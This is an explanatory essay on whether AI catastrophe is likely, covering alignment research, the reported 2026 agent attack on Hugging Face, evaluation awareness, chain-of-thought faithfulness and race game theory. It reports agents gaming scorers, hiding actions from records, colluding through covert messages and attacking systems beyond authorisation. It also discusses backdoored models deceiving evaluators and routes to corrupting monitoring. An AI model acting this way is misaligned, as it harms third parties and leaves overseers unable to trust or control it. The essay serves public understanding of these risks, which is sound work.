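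The scores rose for all ten failures. On another test, which the agents didn't know about, the model retrained with the top method beat the original every time. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In conversations that an automated auditor designed to provoke bad behaviour, the retrained models did better than the originals on almost every failure.

These methods reduce the failures but don't eliminate them. In extra runs on sycophancy, the agents closed only about 23 to 29 percent of the gap. When the agents trained against just one test, the improvement didn't carry over to others.

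Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures, giving them up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea in all seven cases. The comparison favors the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while each winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent cost only about 4 dollars an hour to run, while the researchers received 150 dollars an hour.

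In a smaller experiment, a weaker model helped align a slightly stronger one, as developers may have to do with future systems. Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, this version scored 65 percent on the automated audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples. However, the audit measured only the ten failures that Sonnet was trying to fix, so the score is weak evidence of the model's overall alignment.

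Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, has also produced some practical fixes. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction in a language model's internal activity controls whether it refuses a request. Chen and colleagues' agents used this finding to defend against jailbreaks, combining extra safety training with edits to that direction. Developers would need to read a model's goals to rule out a hidden plan, and that is still far harder than locating the source of one behaviour.

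The weakest step in this argument for optimism is finding the failures. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents can only work on a failure if someone has written a test for it, and a failure may have no test because it is new, or because it was too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. Some failures may appear only after an AI has worked alone for days, which would make each experiment much slower. Carlsmith describes a harder case, in which a system wants to be deployed and so has a reason to behave well during tests. A high score may then not distinguish an aligned system from a deceptive one.

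Chen and colleagues also found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents just resubmitted the same model to try for a luckier score, but some tried to mislead the program that reviewed their proposals. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating. Chen and colleagues note, though, that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and a more determined one might tamper with the scoring itself.

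### Using AI for defence

Steps 4 and 5 of Carlsmith's calculation depend partly on how well people can defend themselves, and AI can help with that. Amodei expects AI to be one of the best defenses against other AI that people build carelessly or use maliciously.

The clearest example comes from computer security. In spring 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release a model called Mythos to the public because it was too good at hacking. Instead, companies including JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft joined its Project Glasswing to patch the flaws that Mythos found in important software. A project like this gives defenders a head start, because they can search their own software before attackers have an equally good tool. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Dean Ball takes the companies' participation as a sign that the danger is real. Ball helped draft the Trump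 administration's plan for AI and does not favor heavy regulation.

A head start can be short. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, soon relayed a Bloomberg report that an unauthorised group had gained access to Mythos through a contractor. It also noted that the security firm VulnCheck could directly link only one publicly catalogued flaw to Glasswing, though that early count is probably a poor guide to what the project has achieved since.

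The entrepreneur Steve Blank argues in *Anthropic Mythos* that the model gives attackers an advantage over defenders, at least for a while. One reason to agree with him is that AI can find flaws faster than people can repair them. If AI finds 1,000 flaws in a hospital's software and the staff fix 990, an attacker with the same tool can still exploit any of the remaining ten.

Safeguards against misuse can also hinder defenders. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face wanted help from leading American models, but their safeguards blocked the work. According to *Hugging Face Hack Exposes The Open-Weight AI Cybersecurity Paradox*, it had to use a weaker model from the Chinese company Z.ai. This complicates Amodei's recommendation of both strong safeguards and the use of AI for defence. Developers could reduce the conflict by giving security teams vetted in advance access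 to less restricted models.

Defence is probably harder in biology. A company can send a software patch to millions of computers in a day, but a new vaccine needs development and trials first, which took most of a year even in the rush against COVID.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak has proposed that aligned AI systems monitor misaligned ones and stay ahead of them, so that no misaligned system becomes capable enough to endanger the world. Barak thinks this will not happen on the current path. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the plan needs a limit on the speed of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set one.

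AI guards also have to be reliable. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents left notes telling later agents how to exploit a weakness in the company's systems. An AI guard that cooperates with the system it is watching offers no protection, so this second reason for optimism depends heavily on the first.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason for optimism in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean that people should treat AI as a powerful tool that society can shape, and not as a separate species that will soon outgrow human control. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples.

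Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) argues that a more capable model affects the world only after companies have turned it into products, people have learned to use them, and organisations and laws have changed. Each stage takes time, and a better model doesn't let people simply skip it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, so people have many chances to intervene. For example, an AI that recommends bank transfers can do only limited harm until the bank lets it send money without approval.

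Narayanan and Kapoor would put most effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. A hospital with offline backups can recover from a cyberattack whichever model the attacker used, while a ban on one dangerous model protects the hospital only until someone builds another. This approach also doesn't depend on calculations like Carlsmith's. A 2024 essay listed in their *At a glance* argues that estimates of existential risk are too unreliable to guide policy.

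The guide argues that people can control AI without aligning it, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". In principle, a company that knew nothing about a system's goals could still limit what the system can access, watch what it does and require human approval for dangerous actions.

Events in 2026 challenge this view. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, before any customer was involved. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably say that giving an agent tools and a route to the internet is a kind of deployment, and that better isolation would have prevented the attack. But OpenAI failed to contain the agents in this test despite having more money and expertise than almost any other company that will use AI agents, which is evidence against the claim that control is easy.

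Slow adoption offers little protection against misuse either, as Narayanan and Kapoor recognise. An attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change its habits. The journalist Derek Thompson accepted their argument about jobs but thought the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons justified restrictions on what AI companies can release. In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that their argument about jobs depends on slow adoption, but their separate argument about misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders and on how much society invests in resilience.

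They still prefer resilience to restrictions, but admit that governments have been reluctant to pay for it. If that continues, they expect governments to eventually take extraordinary measures that are more burdensome and less effective. So this reason for optimism also depends on choices that governments have mostly not yet made.

Narayanan went further in September 2026, after Anthropic published figures on how much of its own AI research Claude was doing. He saw no sign that an intelligence explosion was close. He pointed out that software companies where AI now writes nearly all the code still need engineers and release products only moderately faster. He expects AI research to go the same way, with people doing the work that is hard to specify as a task. He also thinks this human bottleneck is good, because it gives people regular opportunities to oversee the AI.

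However, Narayanan wrote that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without human involvement, could break this arrangement. He thinks it is a much better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a developer uses. This is a significant concession, because the 2025 guide said that policy should focus on deployment even if AI began to improve itself, but Narayanan now supports limits on one way of developing it. He still doubts that such a process would produce superintelligence, since many of the obstacles lie outside the AI.

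It is unclear how close developers are to closing that loop. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes a report in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress. But METR relied on Anthropic's private data and internal measure of capability. The writer Ramez Naam argues that AI can so far automate only short pieces of research, and that each further improvement will require more resources than the last.

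The philosopher Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, points out that someone can accept the view of where AI is heading behind predictions of imminent superintelligence but doubt that it will get there so fast. He thinks it would be wrong to simply dismiss the fast timeline, because many well-informed people take it seriously, including some with impressive forecasting records. If they are right, people will have much less time to build the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

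### Avoidable and unlikely

Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in late 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said he strongly believes AI can lead to a good future, but thinks the whole industry will probably have to depart from the "default path" to get there. Someone could agree with him and still expect a disaster if they doubt the industry will change course.

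Because the risk depends on choices, catastrophe is not inevitable, but it could still be likely. A heavy smoker can greatly reduce the risk of lung cancer by quitting, but a doctor estimating that risk would also want to know how likely the patient is to quit. Halving the probabilities of three of Carlsmith's steps would reduce his risk estimate to an eighth, but developers and governments would have to do what it takes to halve them.

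## Why do pessimists think careful building will not be enough?

The calculation in the last section assumes that careful work can make each step towards disaster less likely. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that care would not save a developer who built superintelligence with present methods, because nobody knows what careful building would involve. Their argument has four premises: developers grow modern AI through training and do not design its inner workings; training a system to behave well does not determine its aims; a much more capable system with different aims would displace people; and nobody could correct the first failure at that level of capability.

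Their nonprofit, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a similar case in a shorter essay, *The Problem*. Colleagues wrote it independently of the book, though both men reviewed it. In the essay, MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments intervene soon and aggressively. They want a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence.

### Grown, not designed

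Unlike an ordinary programmer, who writes instructions that another programmer can read, an AI developer writes a learning procedure and chooses the data. The model starts as billions of more or less random numbers, and the procedure repeatedly adjusts them in whatever direction improves the model's output. The result works, but nobody chose the individual numbers, and nobody knows what most of them do. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 2* describe this as "Grown, Not Crafted."

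The best reply is that people safely use many things they don't fully understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. The AI agents that Chen and colleagues tested reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour without anyone understanding the whole model.

MIRI answers that better tools for looking inside AI systems would still leave a problem, because the same machinery makes a system both useful and dangerous. The persistence that helps an agent finish a difficult job also helps it get around restrictions. MIRI's claim is probably too sweeping, since Arditi and colleagues traced refusals to a single direction in a model's internal activations. But refusing is a simple behaviour compared with pursuing a goal over months.

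Hardly anyone disputes that researchers don't fully understand advanced AI systems. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called it "absolutely ridiculous" in 2024 to conclude from progress in his field that the danger was under control. People disagree about how much understanding safety requires. Aspirin, which doctors prescribed for decades before anyone knew how it worked, is a poor guide because an AI system, unlike a tablet, could behave differently once testing is over.

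### What training leaves behind

Training rewards what a system does, and very different aims can produce the same behaviour, just as an honest cashier and a thief who has noticed the camera will both hand over the right change.

MIRI distinguishes outer alignment, which means choosing a goal that would be safe for a very capable system to pursue, from inner alignment, which means getting any chosen goal into the system. MIRI thinks inner alignment is the more basic problem, and uses evolution to explain why. Natural selection favoured only passing on genes, yet people ended up wanting sweet and fatty food, which was a decent guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. Likewise, MIRI expects an AI to pick up aims that match the developer's target during training but diverge from it when the system gains new options.

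The chess program Stockfish illustrates what MIRI means by an aim. Whatever its opponent does, it finds another way towards winning, though it doesn't want anything in the human sense. AI companies want systems that can finish long projects despite surprises, and such systems need the same persistence. A system like that would treat a person who tries to switch it off or change its goal as another obstacle.

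Critics of the evolution comparison point out that natural selection had no foresight and couldn't intervene as people developed a sweet tooth, whereas developers can test a half-trained model, alter the data and start again. Developers also begin with an enormous amount of human writing. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Amodei argues that models inherit a wide range of humanlike motives from that writing. He thinks the theory behind the pessimists' fears wrongly assumes a machine with one narrow goal.

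Yudkowsky replies that the number of goals makes no difference, since a superintelligence that wants paperclips and staples is as dangerous as one that wants only paperclips. This is a good answer if none of the goals involves people. But the motives a model inherits from human writing might include some concern for people, and even a weak concern could lead a superintelligence to spare them if doing so barely interfered with its other goals. No one yet knows whether training can instil a concern that lasts as the system grows more capable. Present models don't settle the question, because both sides expect them to behave well most of the time and cheat occasionally.

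### Why other aims would be dangerous

MIRI agrees with Carlsmith that power helps with almost any goal. People use land, energy and materials that a superintelligence could use for something else, and they might build a rival to it. It could harm them without hating them, just as builders clear crabgrass from a construction site without hating it.

To show that such a system could win, MIRI asks readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people. In one week they would do about 190 years' worth of thinking. MIRI concedes that experiments would slow them down, which is the point Amodei and the economists make about growth, but expects the scientists to find faster ways of testing.

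Some economists would reply that even a superior partner gains from trade, so a superintelligence would have a reason to keep people around. MIRI answers that the number of horses fell once cars did their work better. MIRI is right, because the theory of comparative advantage shows only that two parties can both gain by trading. It doesn't show that the weaker one will earn enough to live on, or that the stronger one will trade rather than take what it wants.

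A better objection is that MIRI's essay *The Problem* exaggerates how quickly AI overtakes people. The essay claims that AI "vastly outstrips" people at a task very soon after it can do the task at all. A critic said in the comments that this was false of chess, Go, mathematics and programming, among other things. Chess programs could play full games in the 1950s but did not beat a reigning world champion in a match until 1997. A commenter who supports the essay's main point agreed that the passage was exaggerated.

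If systems about as good as skilled people exist for several years before vastly better ones, developers could use them for safety research and to guard against their successors. The critic's rough judgement was that a three-year window of this kind would make an AI takeover about three times less likely. Applying that to MIRI's 90 percent would still leave 30 percent. Another commenter distrusted all such plans because they depend on guesses about a period nobody has seen. So the argument over this premise is now largely about how much time people would have.

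### Getting it right the first time

Engineers usually make new technology safe by letting it fail and fixing what went wrong, which works only if people survive the failures. Developers can learn from failures in AI systems too weak to take over, but they would get no second attempt after a failure in one that could.

One defender of MIRI's position in the thread under *The Problem* compared developing advanced AI to raising a dragon in a city. The keepers can train the dragon while it is young and harmless, but at some point it becomes strong enough to burn the city, and their training has to work on the adult the first time. The defender argued that it makes little difference whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to grow.

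The defender then supposed that two dozen things change between the last system that can't take over and the first that can. Twelve of the changes show up earlier in a milder form, and clever researchers foresee six more, which leaves six surprises. If existing safeguards have an independent 90 percent chance of handling each surprise, they have a 53 percent chance of handling all six (0.9⁶ = 0.53). If the chance for each is 99 percent, the chance for all six is 94 percent. The premise therefore depends on numbers that nobody has measured.

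The critic replied that a difference between the test and the real situation matters only if it affects the result. A machine built in America, for example, usually works in Australia. The critic accepted that the deceptive system Carlsmith describes is a frightening exception, but saw no reason why methods for preventing such scheming should fail at exactly the level of ability where a takeover becomes possible.

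Paul Christiano takes a similar position. He agrees with Yudkowsky that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thinks earlier experiments and failures can teach them something about it. Carlsmith also counts the first critical try among the main difficulties. These well-informed critics accept that there will be a first critical try but disagree about how likely it is to succeed.

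MIRI's defender also argued that companies may not spend two more years on testing, even if that would solve the problem. The defender noted that one of Anthropic's models was already deleting tests that its code failed, and asked where the worldwide halt was. A year later, a much larger failure showed how one leading company responds to warnings.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. Each task required an agent to exploit a particular weakness and bring back hidden data as proof. Some tasks turned out to be impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that an internal research model, never meant for release, was responsible for most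 of what followed.

OpenAI intended the agents to work alone. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later examined the records at OpenAI's offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave one another messages and sent more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. They ran programs on dozens of its servers and obtained passwords and some private data.

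Most of the attackers were apparently looking for information that would help them fool the automatic scorer. This surprised Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, who had assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers. Cotra explains in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that they had already worked out how to produce the answer to any task, but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it as well. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the effort gained them nothing. OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking up solutions online, but agrees that worries about the scorer kept many of them going for days after they had the answer.

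Some agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking another company was probably unauthorised, but carried on. Some also risked failing their own task to get information for the group. A LessWrong discussion of the METR investigation quotes one agent that judged the plan malicious and refused to take part.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the entire attack, but the company did not know whose system it was. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

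The investigation had limits. The three researchers spent six days on site and had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and those agents were often unreliable. Wijk and colleagues also let OpenAI remove confidential information from their report, though they say the report notes any other removal that was important to their conclusions. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, the agents under investigation had disguised some of their actions in the record. The disguises the investigators found were small trials, but better ones would have been harder to find.

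Pessimists can fairly cite this as evidence for their second premise. Nobody told the agents to attack a company, and they kept going after recognising that the attack was out of bounds. OpenAI found that training had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating, which may have taught the main model to behave this way.

Optimists can point to the same finding, because it gives developers something to fix. OpenAI traced the behaviour to rewarded cheating, impossible tasks that the agents rarely gave up on, and very long periods of reasoning, all of which it can change. The agents were also pursuing a good score, which is close to what their training had rewarded, and nothing in the reports suggests a hidden plan against humanity. OpenAI adds that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the attack. The incident is strong evidence that training can produce unwanted persistence,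 but much weaker evidence about what goals a superintelligence would have.

Cotra, speaking for herself and not for METR, is more pessimistic. Compared with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier, the attack felt to her "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", though such a feeling is hard to check. She worries about a rogue deployment, meaning copies of an AI that keep running inside a company without its knowledge. She thinks leading agents could probably set one up by about early 2027. They might then corrupt the company's monitoring and recruit later, more capable models. She does not predict that a takeover would follow at once.

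### Tests and written reasoning

Developers usually look for hidden aims in a model by testing it and reading the reasoning it writes as it works, but both methods have become less reliable.

A test is weak evidence of safety if the model can tell that it is being tested. MIRI compares this to watching a politician play a board game to find out whether he would abuse power. It cites a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a model to follow secret instructions. The model kept them secret during evaluations and sometimes reasoned, badly, about when to lie so that its developers would release it. Because the researchers trained the model to have this secret, the experiment shows that such deception can survive testing but not that it arises without such training.

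*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) gave models transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked which were which. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. Those models are now more than a year old. In July, OpenAI's agents recognised a test, read up on how it worked and planned around the scoring, though they misunderstood how it was scored.

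Investigators learned why the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly by reading their written reasoning, or chain of thought, in which the agents were remarkably frank. But a model doesn't always write down what influenced its answer. In a 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Anthropic researchers slipped hints into test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 percent.

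Developers can also make the problem worse by trying to fix it. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that if they penalised a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning, it could learn to keep cheating without writing down the plan. MIRI had warned that this kind of training would drive dangerous thoughts "underground". OpenAI now plans to use far more computing power to monitor written reasoning. Monitoring can work only as long as that reasoning accurately reflects what the model is doing, so it is a useful safeguard for the systems of 2026 but doubtful for a superintelligence.

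### Whether anyone acts on warnings

Carlsmith hoped that early failures would lead people to correct course. The months before the attack are a small test of that hope. The dates below come from OpenAI's blog post and the accompanying technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An internal team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July alerts did not learn how significant this was |
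| 27 June | A monitoring alert led responders to a test in which agents were passing messages | On-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test |
| 5 July | An alert revealed that agents had taken over an internal system | Staff shut the system down, repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert revealed further suspicious activity | Staff began stopping the tests and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

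Agents had found a new way to exchange messages by 8 July, one day after testing resumed. This was the third warning before the attack began on 11 July. OpenAI's staff acted on it by repairing the weakness, but they did not understand what the agents were doing. OpenAI admits that it could have responded faster to some early signals.

The company did more once the damage was public. It called the attack a "warning shot", locked away the main model and tightened its security. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company also paused some of its training. Two weeks is short, but the most cynical pessimists would not have predicted any pause.

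Yudkowsky and Soares think companies and governments tend to rely on each other to deal with the danger. In *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, an online supplement to their book, they describe meeting officials who believed AI companies had their systems under control and industry staff who believed regulation would fix the problem. They single out Google's chief executive, who called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" but expected humanity to rally as the risk grew. They wrote this in August 2025, and politicians have since given the issue far more attention.

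Warnings about mid-2026 systems came before a catastrophe, and people were slow to act on them. It would be risky to assume that warnings will keep coming. As Cotra points out, the July agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer and made little effort to hide from people. If later agents do try to hide from people, the next failure may be more serious and harder to see.

### Amodei's reply, and the quarrel over "doomerism"

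Amodei shares many of the pessimists' worries but believes that good choices can make the risk very small. Mowshowitz calls this the "operational excellence theory of alignment". In his response to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he grants that bad practice makes AI more dangerous and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he objects that Amodei asserts, without explaining why, that Anthropic would be able to build much more capable systems safely and would notice in time if it couldn't.

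Mowshowitz wants a much better safety case, which is a written argument, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators in some countries require one for a nuclear power station. Amodei could reasonably reply that nobody can write one for a system that doesn't exist yet. But that leaves "very small" as a hope about the future, and his promise to stop if necessary depends on Anthropic's own judgement.

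Mowshowitz and Amodei had already clashed in January over *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay in which Amodei urged readers to avoid "doomerism". He used the word for both the belief that doom is inevitable, which he called false and self-fulfilling, and a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about AI risk. He blamed a political backlash against safety work on people who used sensational language and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them.

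Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, called the label an ad hominem attack and said that Amodei was at his weakest when criticising people more worried than himself. He blamed the backlash mostly on a campaign by people with money and power at stake, and on the public's habit of relaxing when a predicted disaster hasn't happened yet. He conceded that his own side had made some mistakes, including the 2023 letter calling for a pause and some proposed laws that would have covered AI systems that were too small.

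Amodei's first definition of doomerism does not fit Yudkowsky and Soares, whose prediction is conditional. His tactical advice may be sound, since a frightening message can put people off even when it is true. But we can't judge whether training determines a system's aims from an argument's tone or its resemblance to science fiction. Amodei's point about humanlike motives is relevant to that question, and his essay would be stronger if he had said more about it. He presents single-mindedness as an assumption the pessimists overlooked, but they had argued for it at length.

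### Losing influence without a rebellion

Some pessimists think careful building could fail even if every AI did as it was told. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the basic danger is the power superintelligence would give people, because it would make terrible technologies easier to create. He thinks many people mistakenly dismiss the whole risk because they find a rogue AI implausible. He also worries that much alignment research speeds up progress towards dangerous capabilities, since an AI that follows instructions better is also a more useful product.

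Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower route to catastrophe in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served ordinary people partly because these systems needed them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs people to make and share it. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to do what people want.

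Kulveit and colleagues think that people could eventually lose so much influence that they could not get it back, or even secure what they need to live, even if no AI disobeys anyone. Suppose a government comes to raise most of its revenue from a few AI companies. It can then neglect its citizens' schools and health without becoming poorer, much as some oil-rich states can. The companies use their wealth to influence its laws, and those laws lead to still more use of AI. A firm or country that insists on keeping people in charge falls behind its competitors. Each of these steps may look sensible to whoever takes it.

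Making each AI obey its user would not prevent this, because the competition is between the users. The recent fall in labour's share of American output would be an early sign only if AI turned out to be the cause.

The best reply is that people can keep political power after they lose economic power. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they vote, own property and do well under many democratic governments. Good AI advisers might also make it easier for citizens to notice that they were losing power and organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and that no such group would protect a population that nobody needed. A gradual process would at least leave time for laws on ownership, taxation and voting, but these would have to be passed while governments still depended on their citizens.

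## When do rivals slow down instead of racing?

The managers of an AI company may believe that advanced AI could kill everyone and still decide to build it as fast as they can. They may reason that a rival will build it anyway, so holding back would lose them the market without making anyone safer. Whether they are right depends on what each company stands to gain and lose. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, can make this dependence precise.

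### Two companies, two choices

Suppose two companies, Acorn and Birch, can each develop AI carefully or race. The company that wins the market gets 10 and the runner-up gets 2. If both behave the same way, each has an even chance of winning and so expects 6. A company that races against a careful rival always wins, but racing costs it 3 in accidents, lawsuits and lost trust. Acorn's result comes first in each cell:

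| | Birch is careful | Birch races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acorn is careful | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Acorn races | 7, 2 | 3, 3 |

If Birch is careful, Acorn gets 7 by racing and 6 by being careful. If Birch races, Acorn gets 3 by racing and 2 by being careful. Acorn should therefore race whatever Birch does, and Birch should do the same. They end up with 3 each, when they could have had 6 each if both had been careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

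In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show that the usual argument for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI) assumes a game of this kind. They note that only the order of the payoffs matters, which is also true of the numbers above. They reject the argument because they think racing raises several risks, its rewards may be smaller than they look, and it makes opponents more likely to race too.

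### When disaster destroys the winner

In that table, the winner can bear the harm from racing. Katja Grace of AI Impacts objected in Time in 2023 that AI differs from an arms race because the winner may be the AI itself. If people lose control of a system, the outcome is much the same whichever company built it.

To include this, replace the fixed cost of 3 with a chance of a disaster that leaves both companies with nothing. Suppose the chance is 50 percent if one company races and 70 percent if both do:

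| | Birch is careful | Birch races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acorn is careful | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| Acorn races | 5, 1 | 1.8, 1.8 |

Acorn now does best by copying Birch. If Birch is careful, Acorn earns 6 by being careful and 5 by racing. If Birch races, Acorn earns 1.8 by racing and 1 by being careful. This is a coordination problem, because both companies prefer the careful outcome but neither wants to be careful alone.

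This result requires the risk of disaster to be large as well as shared. If the chance of disaster is 20 percent with one racer and 40 percent with two, Acorn expects 8 by racing against a careful rival, and the prisoner's dilemma returns. If the chances are 50 and 90 percent, two racers expect only 0.6 each, so Acorn should be careful even if Birch races.

Grace compares the competition to build advanced AI to a crowd on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully. But one person thinks that Bob might sprint, and that he could sprint more carefully than Bob. If he is mistaken, it is because he overestimates his own skill.

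Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, doubts that going fast is good even for the companies doing it. An obvious reply is that the companies say they are racing and plainly are, which she calls a fair response but not enough to remove her doubt. People can compete hard for something that will hurt them.

The companies may also be at different stages. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which one player is ahead of the other. In one of its four outcomes, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. According to the article, the laggard in this model stops sprinting when it comes to fear a catastrophe more, but not when its supply of chips is cut. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also links unsafe development to the laggard.

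### How much trust cooperation needs

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, worked out when a company should be careful. All three were at OpenAI at the time. In their analysis, Acorn should be careful if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Here p is the probability Acorn assigns to Birch being careful. The other letters are Acorn's payoffs: a if both are careful, b if only Acorn is careful, c if only Acorn races, and d if both race.

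With the numbers from the second table, the condition holds if p is above 44 percent. Two companies that each put p at 40 percent will both race, although both would rather be careful. With the numbers from the first table, the condition fails however much the companies trust each other.

The formula gives five ways to make cooperation more likely. Most of the examples below come from OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), which summarizes the paper.

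| Factor | Change in the formula | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High trust | p rises | Companies publish how much they spend on safety |
| Shared upside | a rises | Fraud and risk specialists from different companies meet to compare methods |
| Low exposure | b rises | The EU required lead-free solder, so electronics makers that complied had little to fear from one that didn't |
| Low advantage | c falls | A company gains little by making USB plugs that fit nobody else's devices |
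| Shared downside | d falls | An accident at one company damages public trust in all of them, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power |

For example, if being the only careful company were worth 1.5 to Acorn instead of 1, Acorn would need 23 percent confidence in Birch instead of 44 percent.

Companies can cooperate in this sense and still compete for customers, as long as each keeps up an acceptable level of safety work. Drug companies also compete to be first, but Askell and colleagues think regulators, courts and customers keep them from abandoning safety by making it expensive to sell unsafe drugs. Those pressures are weaker in AI. Customers can't easily tell how safe a model is, and the threat of a lawsuit is a weak deterrent if the accident would destroy the courts too.

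Companies also deal with each other repeatedly, which gives them a reason to build trust and avoid retaliation. Askell and colleagues therefore expect a single-round payoff table to make cooperation look harder than it is. But they add that very rapid progress would make development more like a single round, since one sprint could decide the outcome before anyone responded. Recursive self-improvement could make progress that fast.

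80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. This policy limits how much OpenAI would lose by being careful alone. It could also discourage rivals from omitting safeguards, because their advantage would not last. But if a rival omits them anyway and OpenAI relaxes its requirements in response, both companies will be less careful and the public will face more risk.

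### More teams and more information

Adding competitors usually makes disaster more likely. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the team's safety level, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

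Armstrong and colleagues also model enmity, which is how much a team dislikes losing to another. At 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The table applies their formulas with enmity set to 1 and maximum skill set to 2, so skill can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
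| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More information makes a disaster more likely because teams can see when cutting corners could decide the race. When every team's skill is public, the best team sets its safety equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a limit of 1. If the enmity is 1 and the team leads by 0.3, its safety is 0.3 and the chance of a disaster is 70 percent. A team that doesn't know where it stands has less reason to cut corners.

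There are exceptions. If skill matters little and enmity between teams is low, the race can be safer when teams know each other's skill than when they know only their own. If skill matters a lot and teams know only their own, adding teams can reduce the danger, because only unskilled teams take risks and they are less likely to win against many rivals.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, reducing enmity between teams always lowers the risk. With five teams and public information, halving enmity lowers it from 67 to 45 percent. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams build trust, agree on common aims or merge. But merging would also leave fewer people in control of a very powerful technology, a danger their model doesn't include.

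### Racing and pacing over time

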